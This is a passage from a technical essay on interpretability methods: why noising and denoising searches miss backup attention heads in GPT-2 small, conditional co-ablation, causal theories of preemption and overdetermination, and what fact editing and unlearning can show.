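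Gong and colleagues knew which heads to remove together because Wang and colleagues had already found them. In most searches, researchers start without that knowledge and score components one at a time.

### What noising and denoising recover

These searches look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses AND, OR and ADDER gates to explain why the searches leave out backups. An AND gate works only if all its inputs are present, an OR gate needs just one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The researchers built each gate in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads, A₁ and A₂. Each head outputs 1, except A₂ in the ADDER gate, which outputs 1.5. An ablated head outputs 0.

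| Heads present | AND: max(0, A₁ + A₂ − 1) | OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − A₁ − A₂) | ADDER: A₁ + A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only A₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A₂ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row and removes one head, while denoising starts from the bottom row and restores one. Both find every input to the ADDER gate. Noising also finds both inputs to the AND gate but misses both inputs to the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

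Most search methods use noising, but they differ in how much of an OR gate they find. A greedy search tests connections one at a time and permanently removes any that make no difference. It removes the first input to the OR gate that it tests, which makes the other essential, so it keeps the input it tests last. Methods that learn which connections to keep also tend to end up with one input, and which one depends on the starting values. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from a gradient, with all other connections in place, find neither input.

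As a result, the same search can return different circuits. The researchers ran each search 30 times with different random seeds. For circuits of 5,000 connections in the name-completion task, two runs of the greedy search differed on average by about 127 more connections with noising alone than with noising and denoising combined. For the method that learns which connections to keep, they differed by about 510 more.

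The researchers also classify connections by comparing the two kinds of search. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising does, and to an ADDER gate if both do. When they removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small, the results mostly fitted these labels. Removing one connection had little effect in OR gates, but in AND gates it did about as much damage as removing two. However, the labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps more than the denoising search, some additive connections appear only in the larger circuit and look like parts of AND gates. The researchers limit this error by keeping the two circuits the same size.

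In the name-completion task, OR gates mostly received connections from heads with the same role, such as several S-inhibition heads that feed the same backup name mover. AND gates combined heads with different roles. The researchers suggest that the inputs to an OR gate are backups or interchangeable. But the roles are Wang and colleagues' labels, and the eight backup name movers share a label even though they attend to the names in different ways.

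The analysis also assumes that each gate connects directly to the output. Combining two gates can defeat both searches. Suppose that a model gives the right answer if it has A or B, and also has C:

output = (A OR B) AND C

Noising A changes nothing because B is still there, and denoising A changes nothing because C is still missing. The same is true of B, so testing components one at a time misses both A and B with either method. To find B, a researcher has to remove A, leave C alone, and then test B. The backup name movers may be in a similar position, since they need information from earlier heads before they can favour the right name.

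### Splitting a noising effect in two

Vaidyanathan and colleagues express the difference between noising and denoising as a number. Let Y be the model's score, *a* a normal prompt and *a′* an altered one. For a given head, the experimenter runs the model four times:

- Y(a), the normal prompt
- Y(a′), the altered prompt
- Y(a, M′), the normal prompt with the head's output from the altered one
- Y(a′, M), the altered prompt with the head's output from the normal one

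Noising measures Y(a) − Y(a, M′). Denoising measures Y(a′, M) − Y(a′), which the researchers call the pure indirect effect because only the head's own output has changed from the altered run. The difference between these two effects is

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M) − Y(a, M′) + Y(a′)

so that

noising effect = pure indirect effect + INT

For either head of the OR gate, INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Adding the pure indirect effect, which is 1, gives a noising effect of 0. INT is +1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. The interaction between two removals has the opposite sign to INT, so it is positive for an OR gate.

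In GPT-2 small, noising understates the effect of name mover 9.9 because of INT. The head has a pure indirect effect of 2.58, the largest of all 144 heads, but its INT is −2.28, so its noising effect is only 0.29 and it ranks 12th by noising. Denoising can understate the effect of heads that rank highly by noising. Head 5.5, which helps to detect the repeated name, has a pure indirect effect of 0.02 and a noising effect of 1.08. It ranks second by noising and 19th by denoising.

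Across all heads, the two rankings can differ widely. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they have no overall relation. On the name-completion task, when the altered sentence used unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 for GPT-2 small and 0.15 for GPT-2 medium. On a task about years, it was 0.10 for GPT-2 XL.

These low values depend on the altered prompts as well as on the models. When the altered sentence only swapped the two names, the correlation for GPT-2 small rose to 0.92, and on a grammar task in which a single word changed between singular and plural, it was 0.996. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

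|INT| ≤ ‖change in the head‖ × ‖change in everything that bypasses it‖ × maximum curvature

where curvature measures how far the later computation departs from a straight line. A small example shows why similar prompts give small interactions. Suppose that the output is M × B and both are 1 on the normal prompt. If both are 0 on the altered prompt, the noising effect is 1, the pure indirect effect is 0 and INT is 1. If both fall only to 0.9, the noising effect is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the pure indirect effect is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, and INT is just 0.01.

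Rankings that agree can still be incomplete. In the noising ranking with swapped names, all four of the circuit's induction heads, including 5.5, fall outside the top 26, because both sentences contain a repeated name and these heads behave much the same on each. A search method that performs well on artificial models may also still miss backups in trained ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 programs that other researchers had compiled into transformers as benchmarks, and in 99 of them INT was essentially zero throughout.

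### Groups of heads

Removing whole circuits has the same problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit with the outputs those heads produce on a sentence with unrelated names. They then did the same for the other 118 heads and for all 144.

| Heads removed | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 |
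| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing every head did less damage than removing only the circuit for 860 of the 1,000 pairs of sentences. The 118 other heads help the model while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is removed. Removing them as well then raises the score by 1.08. The damage from removing a circuit can therefore include harm from the remaining heads, so it does not reliably measure what the circuit contributed.

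Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose that INT explains why noising scores underestimate backup heads, and five of the eight backup name movers have a negative INT. To test whether these heads take over from the name movers, they also measured each head's interaction with the three name movers as a group. A positive value means that removing the head does more damage, or less good, after the name movers have been removed.

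| Backup head | INT | Interaction with the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.37 | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | −0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10.6 | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| 9.0 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| 10.2 | −0.07 | +0.26 |
| 11.2 | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| 11.9 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| 9.7 | +0.18 | +0.03 |

The two columns hardly match. Head 10.10 has the most negative INT but matters no more after the removal than before, while head 11.2 has an INT near zero and changes most. INT compares a head with the rest of the model as a whole, whereas the question about backups concerns three particular heads on a normal prompt. The same mismatch occurs in the combined gate, where INT for A is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 even though A becomes indispensable once B is removed.

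A positive interaction between two heads doesn't always mean that one backs up the other, either. Removing the negative name mover 10.7 raises the score by 1.25 when the S-inhibition head 8.6 is intact, but by only 0.62 when 8.6 is missing. The interaction is about +0.63 because 10.7 lowers the score less without 8.6, but it still lowers it, so it isn't replacing 8.6.

Measuring interactions can still reveal compensation that nobody had documented. GPT-2 small can complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing MLP layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, removing layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two layers must therefore overlap in part of what they do. Earlier researchers had described the first MLP layers as mostly a chain, in which each layer relies on the ones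 before it. Removing two layers of a chain together should lower the score by less than the sum of the separate losses.

### Conditional co-ablation, step by step

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues introduced, looks for components that become important once others have gone. The researcher has to supply the primary components. For the three name movers in GPT-2 small, the procedure is:

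1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove each of the other 141 heads on its own and measure how much the output changes.
3. Remove the three name movers together and record the new logits.
4. With the name movers still missing, remove each of the 141 heads again, one at a time, and measure the change from step 3.
5. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 4.

A head scores zero if it matters equally with and without the name movers, however important it is, and gets a positive score if it matters more without them.

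The method measures a change in the output with a weighted variance. If removing a head changes the logit of token *i* by *v*ᵢ, and the intact model gives that token a probability of *p*ᵢ, the size of the change is

E(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

Suppose that "Mary" has a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and that removing a head lowers only the logit of "Mary", by 1. Then v̄ has a size of 0.8, and E is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If the removal lowered both logits by 1, the probabilities would stay the same and E would be 0. Calculating E doesn't require knowing the right answer, but because E squares the changes, a head that starts to harm that answer can score as highly as one that starts to support it.

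The score can also distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part, which measures of single parts in the intact model cannot do. Gong and colleagues prove this using the output *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*, where *q* is 1 with the primary components present and 0 without them, and the backup's activation *b* is 1. When *q* is 1, the output is 1 whatever *b* is, but when *q* is 0, removing the backup takes the output from 1 to 0. The backup therefore gets a positive score, while a part that does not appear in the formula scores zero.

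They also prove that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary components. With three name movers, there are seven interactions: three with single name movers, three with pairs and one with all three. Measuring only the interactions with single name movers would take 567 runs instead of 283 and would miss the other four.

### Finding the known backups

To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads by score and checked where the eight documented backups fell. A random backup ranked above a random other head with probability 0.941. The best standard score taken from the intact model reached 0.665. Ranking heads by their importance after the removal, without subtracting their importance before it, gave 0.758. Applying the same subtraction to a gradient-based score gave 0.938, so comparing importance before and after the removal matters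 more than the choice of importance measure.

A value of 0.941 can make the result look better than it is, because only eight of the 141 heads are backups. Four of the backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and about six were in the top 20.

The benchmark might also favour the method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to choose a second set of five heads, which attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little to the score. Conditional co-ablation recovered these heads better, at 0.983, although three of the five were also documented backups.

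Some measures of the intact model did almost as well on the original eight. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to the right name gave 0.96. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only measures of a single part, and the first measure compares each head with the name movers. The second requires knowing what a name mover does. A researcher could therefore use the intact model to find candidates and removals to test them.

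Recovering the backups depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the score and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets recovered the backups at 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The method also did worse when irrelevant heads were mixed in with the name movers, falling from 0.92 with one extra head to 0.74 with four. The growth in the backups is therefore not a general response to a certain amount of damage.

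The method's description of backups as dormant fits the data less well. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much removing a backup lowered the score at each step. The average loss rose from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The first quarter produced as large an increase as the last. A coupling between name movers and backups that is always active would produce this steady rise, but so could abrupt changes in individual heads or sentences, once averaged.

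### Freezing the recovered heads

After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model. The score fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the documented backups and an average of 0.27 when they froze random heads, though the results for random heads varied widely. The eight heads' response to the removal thus helped to preserve the answer.

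But a large loss from freezing a set of heads does not show that they are backups. Freezing the eight heads with the highest gradient-based scores in the intact model caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. Freezing the heads that were most active along with the name movers caused a loss of 1.97. Freezing a counterweight would also add to the loss.

Gong and colleagues compared the two methods on twelve cases, using three forms of prompt for each of four sets of primary heads. For every other head, they calculated its conditional co-ablation score on one set of prompts and the loss from freezing it alone on another. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but it averaged +0.123, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.201. The average for each set of primary heads ranged from 0.030 for heads that detect duplicate tokens to 0.204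 for the name movers. Even where the method is best at finding labelled backups, its score only weakly predicts how much of the repair each head carries out. One reason may be that the freezing test takes into account whether a head helps or harms the answer, while the score does not.

No one has labelled the backups in the eight other models. The researchers took each model's four strongest induction heads, which help it continue a repeated sequence, as the primary set. They removed these together with the ten other heads that scored highest, and compared the damage with that from removing the same four and ten random heads. Removing the high-scoring heads did more damage in all eight models, on average 6.7 times as much. However, the gradient-based method that had reached only 0.665 on GPT-2 small averaged 6.9 times on this test. Removing a group of heads can also increase the damage when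 none of them is a backup, if the rest of the model depends on them.

### Conditional importance and its causes

These experiments show that some heads matter more when others are missing, but not why. Conditional co-ablation can give the same positive score to redundant copies whose combined effect is capped, different mechanisms that do the same job, and a backup that becomes active after a loss. To tell these apart, a researcher still needs to freeze activations and vary the inputs.

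The eight heads labelled "backup" in GPT-2 small are a mixed group. Three of the four that behave most like name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) had almost no interaction with the name movers in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment. A method that recovered all eight would therefore include some that hardly become more important when the name movers are removed, at least when the replacement values come from a real sentence.

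### A circuit that the model needs

Some behaviours do not survive the removal of their circuit. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between a noun for a person and a noun for a thing as the next word. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" fits a thing. Their score is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things.

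The researchers ranked the connections in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B with a gradient-based method. They then restored the highest-ranked connections in runs on the second kind of sentence, adding more until at least 85 percent of the difference between the two scores returned. This took 1.74 percent of the connections in Qwen and between 7 and 13 percent in the other models. Restoring the same number of random connections recovered almost none of the difference. Searches that started from three different samples of sentences produced largely the same circuits.

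Punzo and colleagues conclude that these circuits are necessary for the behaviour as well as sufficient, so whatever lay outside them could not fully take over. Removing the name movers has the opposite result, but the two cases are not directly comparable. The name movers are three heads, whereas the animacy circuits contain up to 13 percent of a model's connections and include many MLP layers. A circuit that large may contain both the primary components and their backups, so removing it could remove both.

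One could also remove the first circuit and search the rest of the model for a second one. Finding no compact second circuit would be evidence against a separate, concentrated backup. The model could still have a backup that depends on part of the first circuit, such as the first MLP layer, which was among the most important components in all four models. It could also have many weak connections that perform the task together, or a backup that operates only on other kinds of sentence. The circuits transferred unevenly to related animacy tasks, so the models may well use partly different connections for them.

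### The cost of trying combinations

A researcher who knew that there were eight backup heads, but not which ones, would have about 3 trillion possible groups to test among the 141 heads. Based on Gong and colleagues' measurements, a single GPU takes about 0.02 seconds to test one removal in GPT-2 small on 48 prompts, so testing every group would take roughly 2,000 years. Conditional co-ablation takes 5.7 seconds on GPT-2 small and about six minutes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 heads.

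Most of this saving comes from knowing the primary components in advance. Without that knowledge, a researcher could try each of the 487,344 sets of three heads in GPT-2 small as the primary set. This would take about 16 days at the same speed, and far longer in a larger model. The researcher would also need to recognise the right set without labelled backups to check against.

Conditional co-ablation also tests the remaining heads one at a time, so like pairwise tests it can miss a function that three heads duplicate. It finds the third head only if the researcher supplies the other two as primary components. This mattered little in GPT-2 small, where supplying a single name mover still recovered the backups at 0.94. But those heads overlap only partially, and heads that duplicate each other more fully would be harder to find.

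Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that only a full search is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that a full search is impractical in current models. They suggest narrowing it by first grouping components that seem to do the same job, as Wang and colleagues did by hand. This makes the search practical, but it favours backups that resemble the primary components, because a part that does the same job by an unfamiliar mechanism is the least likely to be put in the right group.

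### States that the network never meets

Removing several heads at once gives later layers an input that no sentence would produce in the normal model. A critic can therefore object that components that become important after the removal may be reacting to the abnormal input, and that their behaviour is weak evidence of how the normal model works.

Some of Gong and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this objection. They repeated the method with four kinds of replacement: zeros, averages, outputs from random positions in other sentences, and random numbers with a realistic spread. The backups ranked near the top each time, with values from 0.941 to 0.974. The 16 matched sets disturbed the output as much as the name movers did, but they didn't expose the backups. The backups also mattered more even when the name movers had lost only a quarter of their output, a much milder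 change than removal.

None of this rules out the objection, because the matched sets may have produced less unusual states inside the model even though they had a similar effect on the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took all replacement values from one real sentence, which makes the replaced heads consistent with each other but not with the rest of the network. In their test of the 26 circuit heads, the other 118 heads received signals that belonged to two sentences with different names. This mismatch may have caused part of the harm that those 118 heads did.

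How much the objection matters depends on what a researcher wants to know. Someone who plans to disable a behaviour by deleting heads needs to know how the damaged model behaves, so the abnormal state is the relevant one. To learn what a head normally does, researchers need evidence from ordinary text, such as Rushing and Nanda's observation that the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when all the name movers are intact.

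## Which part is responsible, and what its removal can show

When a later layer makes up for one that an experimenter has removed, either layer could be considered responsible for the answer, since the removed layer produced it in the intact network and the later layer would produce it after the removal. McGrath and colleagues raise the question of which layer is responsible at the end of their paper on the Hydra effect. They leave it open, but suggest that the study of actual causality may help. This field studies what caused a particular event, such as last week's fire, rather than what causes fires in general.

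### The but-for test

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on the idea that one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lawyers call this the but-for test, as Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. An ablation applies the same test to a component of a network.

Lewis held that an event that passes the test is a cause, but that some causes fail it. One reason is overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each would have been enough alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and shatter it. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered the bottle, so neither throw passes the test. Likewise, neither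 of two active copies of a component passes if each alone would bring the output to its ceiling.

The other reason is preemption, in which one cause acts and a second would have acted if the first had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who take aim at a dictator. Assassin B sees A pull the trigger and holds his fire, and A's shot kills the dictator. B would have killed him if A had not fired, so A's action fails the test even though it caused the death. In another version of the bottle story, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks, but Suzy's hits the bottle first and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle had stood.

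Philosophers call the assassins a case of early preemption, because B's attempt stops before A's has finished. The bottle is a case of late preemption, because Billy's rock is on its way the whole time. The small systems in earlier sections include an example of each. In the compensating system, B outputs nothing as long as A works, like the assassin who holds his fire. In the system with a gate, B always has an activation of 1, but the gate keeps it from the output while A's signal is strong. A researcher who recorded only activations would find B inactive in the compensating system and active in the gated one, although it is an unused backup in both.

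Lewis handled early preemption by following a chain of events. Once A's bullet is in the air, B has already decided not to fire, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A. This does not work for the bottle case, because Billy's rock is also on its way throughout the flight of Suzy's rock.

Following chains of dependence can also lead to the wrong cause. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Mueller expects such chains to be common in neural networks, where many paths usually connect two components. Showing that A affects B and that B affects the network's answer therefore does not show that A affects the answer.

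### Holding the backup fixed

Halpern's solution is to apply the but-for test while keeping some other facts as they were. For the version of the bottle story in which Suzy's rock arrives first, he uses these equations, where 1 means that something happens and 0 that it does not:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws AND NOT Suzy hits

Bottle shatters = Suzy hits OR Billy hits

Both children throw, but only Suzy hits the bottle, so "Suzy hits" is 1 and "Billy hits" is 0. If we take away Suzy's throw and let everything else respond, "Billy hits" becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters. If we take away her throw but hold "Billy hits" at its actual value of 0, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause. Billy's throw does not, because the bottle would shatter without it no matter which variables we held at their actual values.

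On Halpern's definition, C is a cause of E if three conditions hold:

1. C and E both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables such that, with those variables frozen at their actual values, changing C would have prevented E.
3. No smaller part of C meets the first two conditions.

The frozen variables and the alternative value of C are together called a witness. Earlier versions of the definition also let the analyst set other variables to values they did not actually have, for example by supposing that Billy never threw.

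Halpern treats overdetermination differently. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. If we remove the lightning but keep the match as it actually was, the forest still burns, so the lightning is not a cause by itself. The lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. Applied to networks, this makes two active copies jointly responsible for an answer, whereas a primary component with a dormant backup is responsible alone.

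### Primaries and backups in GPT-2 small

Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and expects ordinary ablations to find the primary component and miss the backup. But ablation finds the primary component only to the extent that the backup fails to compensate for its loss. With a perfect backup, removing the primary component would not change the output, just as the bottle would still break without Suzy's throw because Billy's rock would hit it.

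Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that ablation nearly missed the primary components in GPT-2 small. On the name-completion task, the name movers scored only 0.14 and the backup name movers 0.74 when the researchers measured the loss from replacing each in the ordinary way. When they also held later components at their normal values as witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

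The order of the layers is probably part of the reason, since only later components can respond to a removal. The three name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and six of the eight backups are in layers 10 and 11, so the backups have fewer components after them to compensate for their removal. A ranking by ablation can therefore place late components above earlier ones that contribute more.

The score of 0.74 also shows that the backups are not like Billy, whose throw made no difference. Both groups therefore share responsibility for the normal answer, and the name movers have the larger share under the scores with witnesses.

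Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where several components act at once and each is enough to produce the same output. The effects of components that favour the same answer usually add up, so removing any one of them measurably reduces the total. A clear case would need a later step that caps the combined effect at a level each component can reach alone.

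### Whether the answer depends on what is frozen

A sceptic can object that this method gives whatever answer the researcher wants, because the result depends on what is frozen. Halpern accepts that his verdicts depend on the variables in the model. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) shows that a model recording only who threw and whether the bottle broke treats the two children identically, and that telling them apart requires adding variables for whose rock hit.

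Halpern gives an example in which whether an event counts as a cause depends on which of two reasonable models we use. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks join again further on. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival. If each track has its own variable, we can hold "the train took the left track" at its actual value of 0. Without the flip, the train would then be on neither track and would not arrive, so flipping the switch counts as a cause. Halpern suggests excluding such cases because a train on neither track is abnormal.

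The same difficulty arises in a language model, since a frozen backup and a missing primary component would not normally occur together. The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If a head and its backup are in the same layer and the researcher treats that layer as one component, there is no separate backup to freeze.

Counterweights cause a more specific problem. Halpern discusses a story in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives, as he would have if neither had acted. But if we hold the assassin's action fixed, removing the antidote kills the victim, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. Most people would disagree, since the antidote only counteracted a danger it had created.

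The counterweight system from the worked example has a similar structure. Removing A causes a loss of 0.1 if B is free to respond and 1 if B is frozen. The larger figure measures what A adds, but it leaves out the response in B that A triggers, which cancels most of that contribution. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the problem is general. They say the strategy that lets counterfactual theories handle overdetermination and preemption gives wrong results for switches and for one kind of double prevention, in which one event stops another that would have prevented the outcome.

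### Averaging over the choices

Vaidyanathan and colleagues respond that researchers rarely know in advance which components to freeze, so they average over many choices. Each draw divides the model into components to replace, later components to freeze, and the rest, which respond freely. They call the average loss the witness-integrated set effect.

In the example used earlier to explain freezing, removing A cost 0.8 when B could respond and 2 when B was frozen. If B is frozen in a share *p* of the draws, the average is

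0.8 + 1.2*p*

which is 1.4 when *p* is one half. Averaging means that no single choice decides the result, but the result still depends on how often each choice comes up. It also combines two different quantities, and a researcher who wants to know how much B compensates needs them separately.

Averaging over every combination would take too long in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained an algorithm, JuntaLearner, to look for the sets of heads with the largest effects. It begins with large sets, which can include both a component and its backup, then moves to smaller ones to separate the members. They tested it on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

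Freezing mattered less than testing heads in groups. Shrinking the sets by group testing improved the results in all three models compared with training on single heads. Freezing all eligible later heads made the results worse in GPT-2 and Llama, and in Qwen3 it improved one measure and worsened two. With the default settings, which froze nothing in any of the three models, JuntaLearner did about as well on average as measuring every head's effect separately. Its advantage was clearer in Llama, where it also took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97.

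These tests show how useful the resulting rankings are, but not which components are truly responsible. Halpern likewise says of his own work that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, only that it is useful. The choice of what to freeze should therefore depend on the question. To explain how the intact model reached its answer, a researcher should freeze the backups and check separately for counterweights. To predict what the model will do after someone deletes a component, the researcher should leave everything else free to respond.

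### Four claims about a part

Disputes over which part is responsible often mix up four claims that a removal might be thought to support:

- The part is active: it contributes to the answer in the intact network.
- It is necessary: the answer fails without it.
- It is sufficient: the part can produce the answer without the others.
- Changing it will change the behaviour for good.

Part A in four of the systems from the worked example shows how the first three come apart.

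| System | What A contributes | Loss from removing A | Output with only A left | When removing A destroys the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 1 | 0 | 1 | B is missing |
| Degenerate | 1 | 0 | 1 | B is missing or x₂ is 0 |
| Distributed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Never |
| Compensating | 1 | 0 | 1 | B is missing or frozen |

A is active in all four systems but necessary in none of them, at least on ordinary inputs with the other parts intact. It is sufficient in every system except the distributed one. The backup in the compensating system is neither active nor necessary while A works, but it is sufficient once A is removed.

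If removing a part does no harm, that is therefore evidence only against the claim that the part is necessary under the conditions of the test. The part may still have been active, even if it has no backup. McGrath and colleagues give an extreme case of erasure, in which a later component cancels everything an earlier one writes, so removing the earlier one changes nothing.

If removing a component harms performance, that suggests the component is necessary, but denoising is needed to test whether it is sufficient. Mueller recommends using both kinds of test, including activating a component on inputs where it is normally inactive, because this can reveal causes that single ablations miss.

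The difference between necessary and sufficient also matters for whole circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained JuntaLearner to find heads whose replacement destroys a behaviour. They compared it with Matryoshka Attribution, which is trained to find heads that preserve the behaviour when all the others are replaced. Across 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner did better at destroying the behaviour in 12, and Matryoshka Attribution did better at preserving it in eight. A set of heads may be enough to support a behaviour even if backups elsewhere can sustain that behaviour when the set is replaced.

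A set of components may be necessary for a task without being specific to it. The researchers therefore subtracted the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. One gradient-based method found heads in Qwen3 whose removal was among the most damaging on four of the five tasks. On three tasks, however, its overall score after the subtraction was negative, so removing the heads tended to harm the other tasks more than the target task. Many of the same heads ranked near the top for every task.

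### Locating a fact and editing it

The fourth claim matters most to someone who wants to correct or remove facts stored in a model. A seemingly reasonable approach is to find the components that hold a fact and change them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that the model completed correctly.

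They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising. For a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the normal output of a few neighbouring MLP layers at a time and measured how much of the probability this restored. Layers that restored a large share seemed to carry the fact.

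Next they edited the model with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing finds the right place to edit, the score should be higher at layers with a larger tracing effect.

At layer 6, the layer usually edited with this method in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the editing scores was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent.

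These figures may understate how useful tracing is, because the scores left little variation for it to explain. The average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

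Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that the model builds at others. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. A successful edit shows that a change at that layer can alter the answer, but it is not evidence that the fact was stored there. Tracing shows where the fact travels in the unedited model. The experiments covered short factual sentences and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

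### Whether a change lasts

An edit that overrides a fact may leave the original in place. Suppose that several layers together add 3 to the logit of "Seattle", and that an edit elsewhere adds 8 to the logit of "Rome". The model now prefers "Rome" by 5. If later training weakened the edit to 2, the model would prefer "Seattle" again without learning anything new about the Space Needle. Hase and colleagues measured what the edited models answered, which does not test whether the change would last.

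The same gap affects unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. A test right after the procedure can show that the model no longer gives an answer, and an ablation can show that the answer depended on certain components. The weights stay fixed during both tests, so neither shows what further training would do.

Two removals can have the same immediate effect even though training can reverse only one of them. For example, the two-parameter model used earlier to explain flat directions multiplies its input by *a* and *b*, and training lowers the error (*ab* − 1)². Setting *a* to 0 while *b* stays at 1 makes every output 0, but the slope of the error with respect to *a* is then −2, so ordinary training raises *a* again. If each step changes *a* by a tenth of the slope and leaves *b* alone, *a* reaches 0.89 after ten steps. Setting both *a* and *b*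 to 0 also makes every output 0, but both slopes are then 0, so ordinary training never restores either parameter.

A large network has many more routes than this, so removing two parts would not guarantee a lasting change. The example shows only that the size of the immediate loss does not determine how long it will last. What matters is how much of the machinery is left for training to build on, and this differs between the four phenomena:

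| How the network carries the function | What may be left after a removal |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | Any copy that the researcher did not remove |
| Degeneracy | A different mechanism, which may work only on some inputs |
| Distributed representation | The remaining units or, if the researcher removed the shared direction, the earlier components that supplied the signal |
| Adaptive compensation | A backup that training could strengthen |

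To find out whether knowledge persists after unlearning, a researcher has to train the model further and test it again. A correct answer then does not prove that any of the knowledge survived, because the model may have learned it afresh. The researcher therefore has to compare the model with a similar one that never had the knowledge and receives the same training. If the unlearned model regains the knowledge much faster than the other model learns it, some of it was probably still there.
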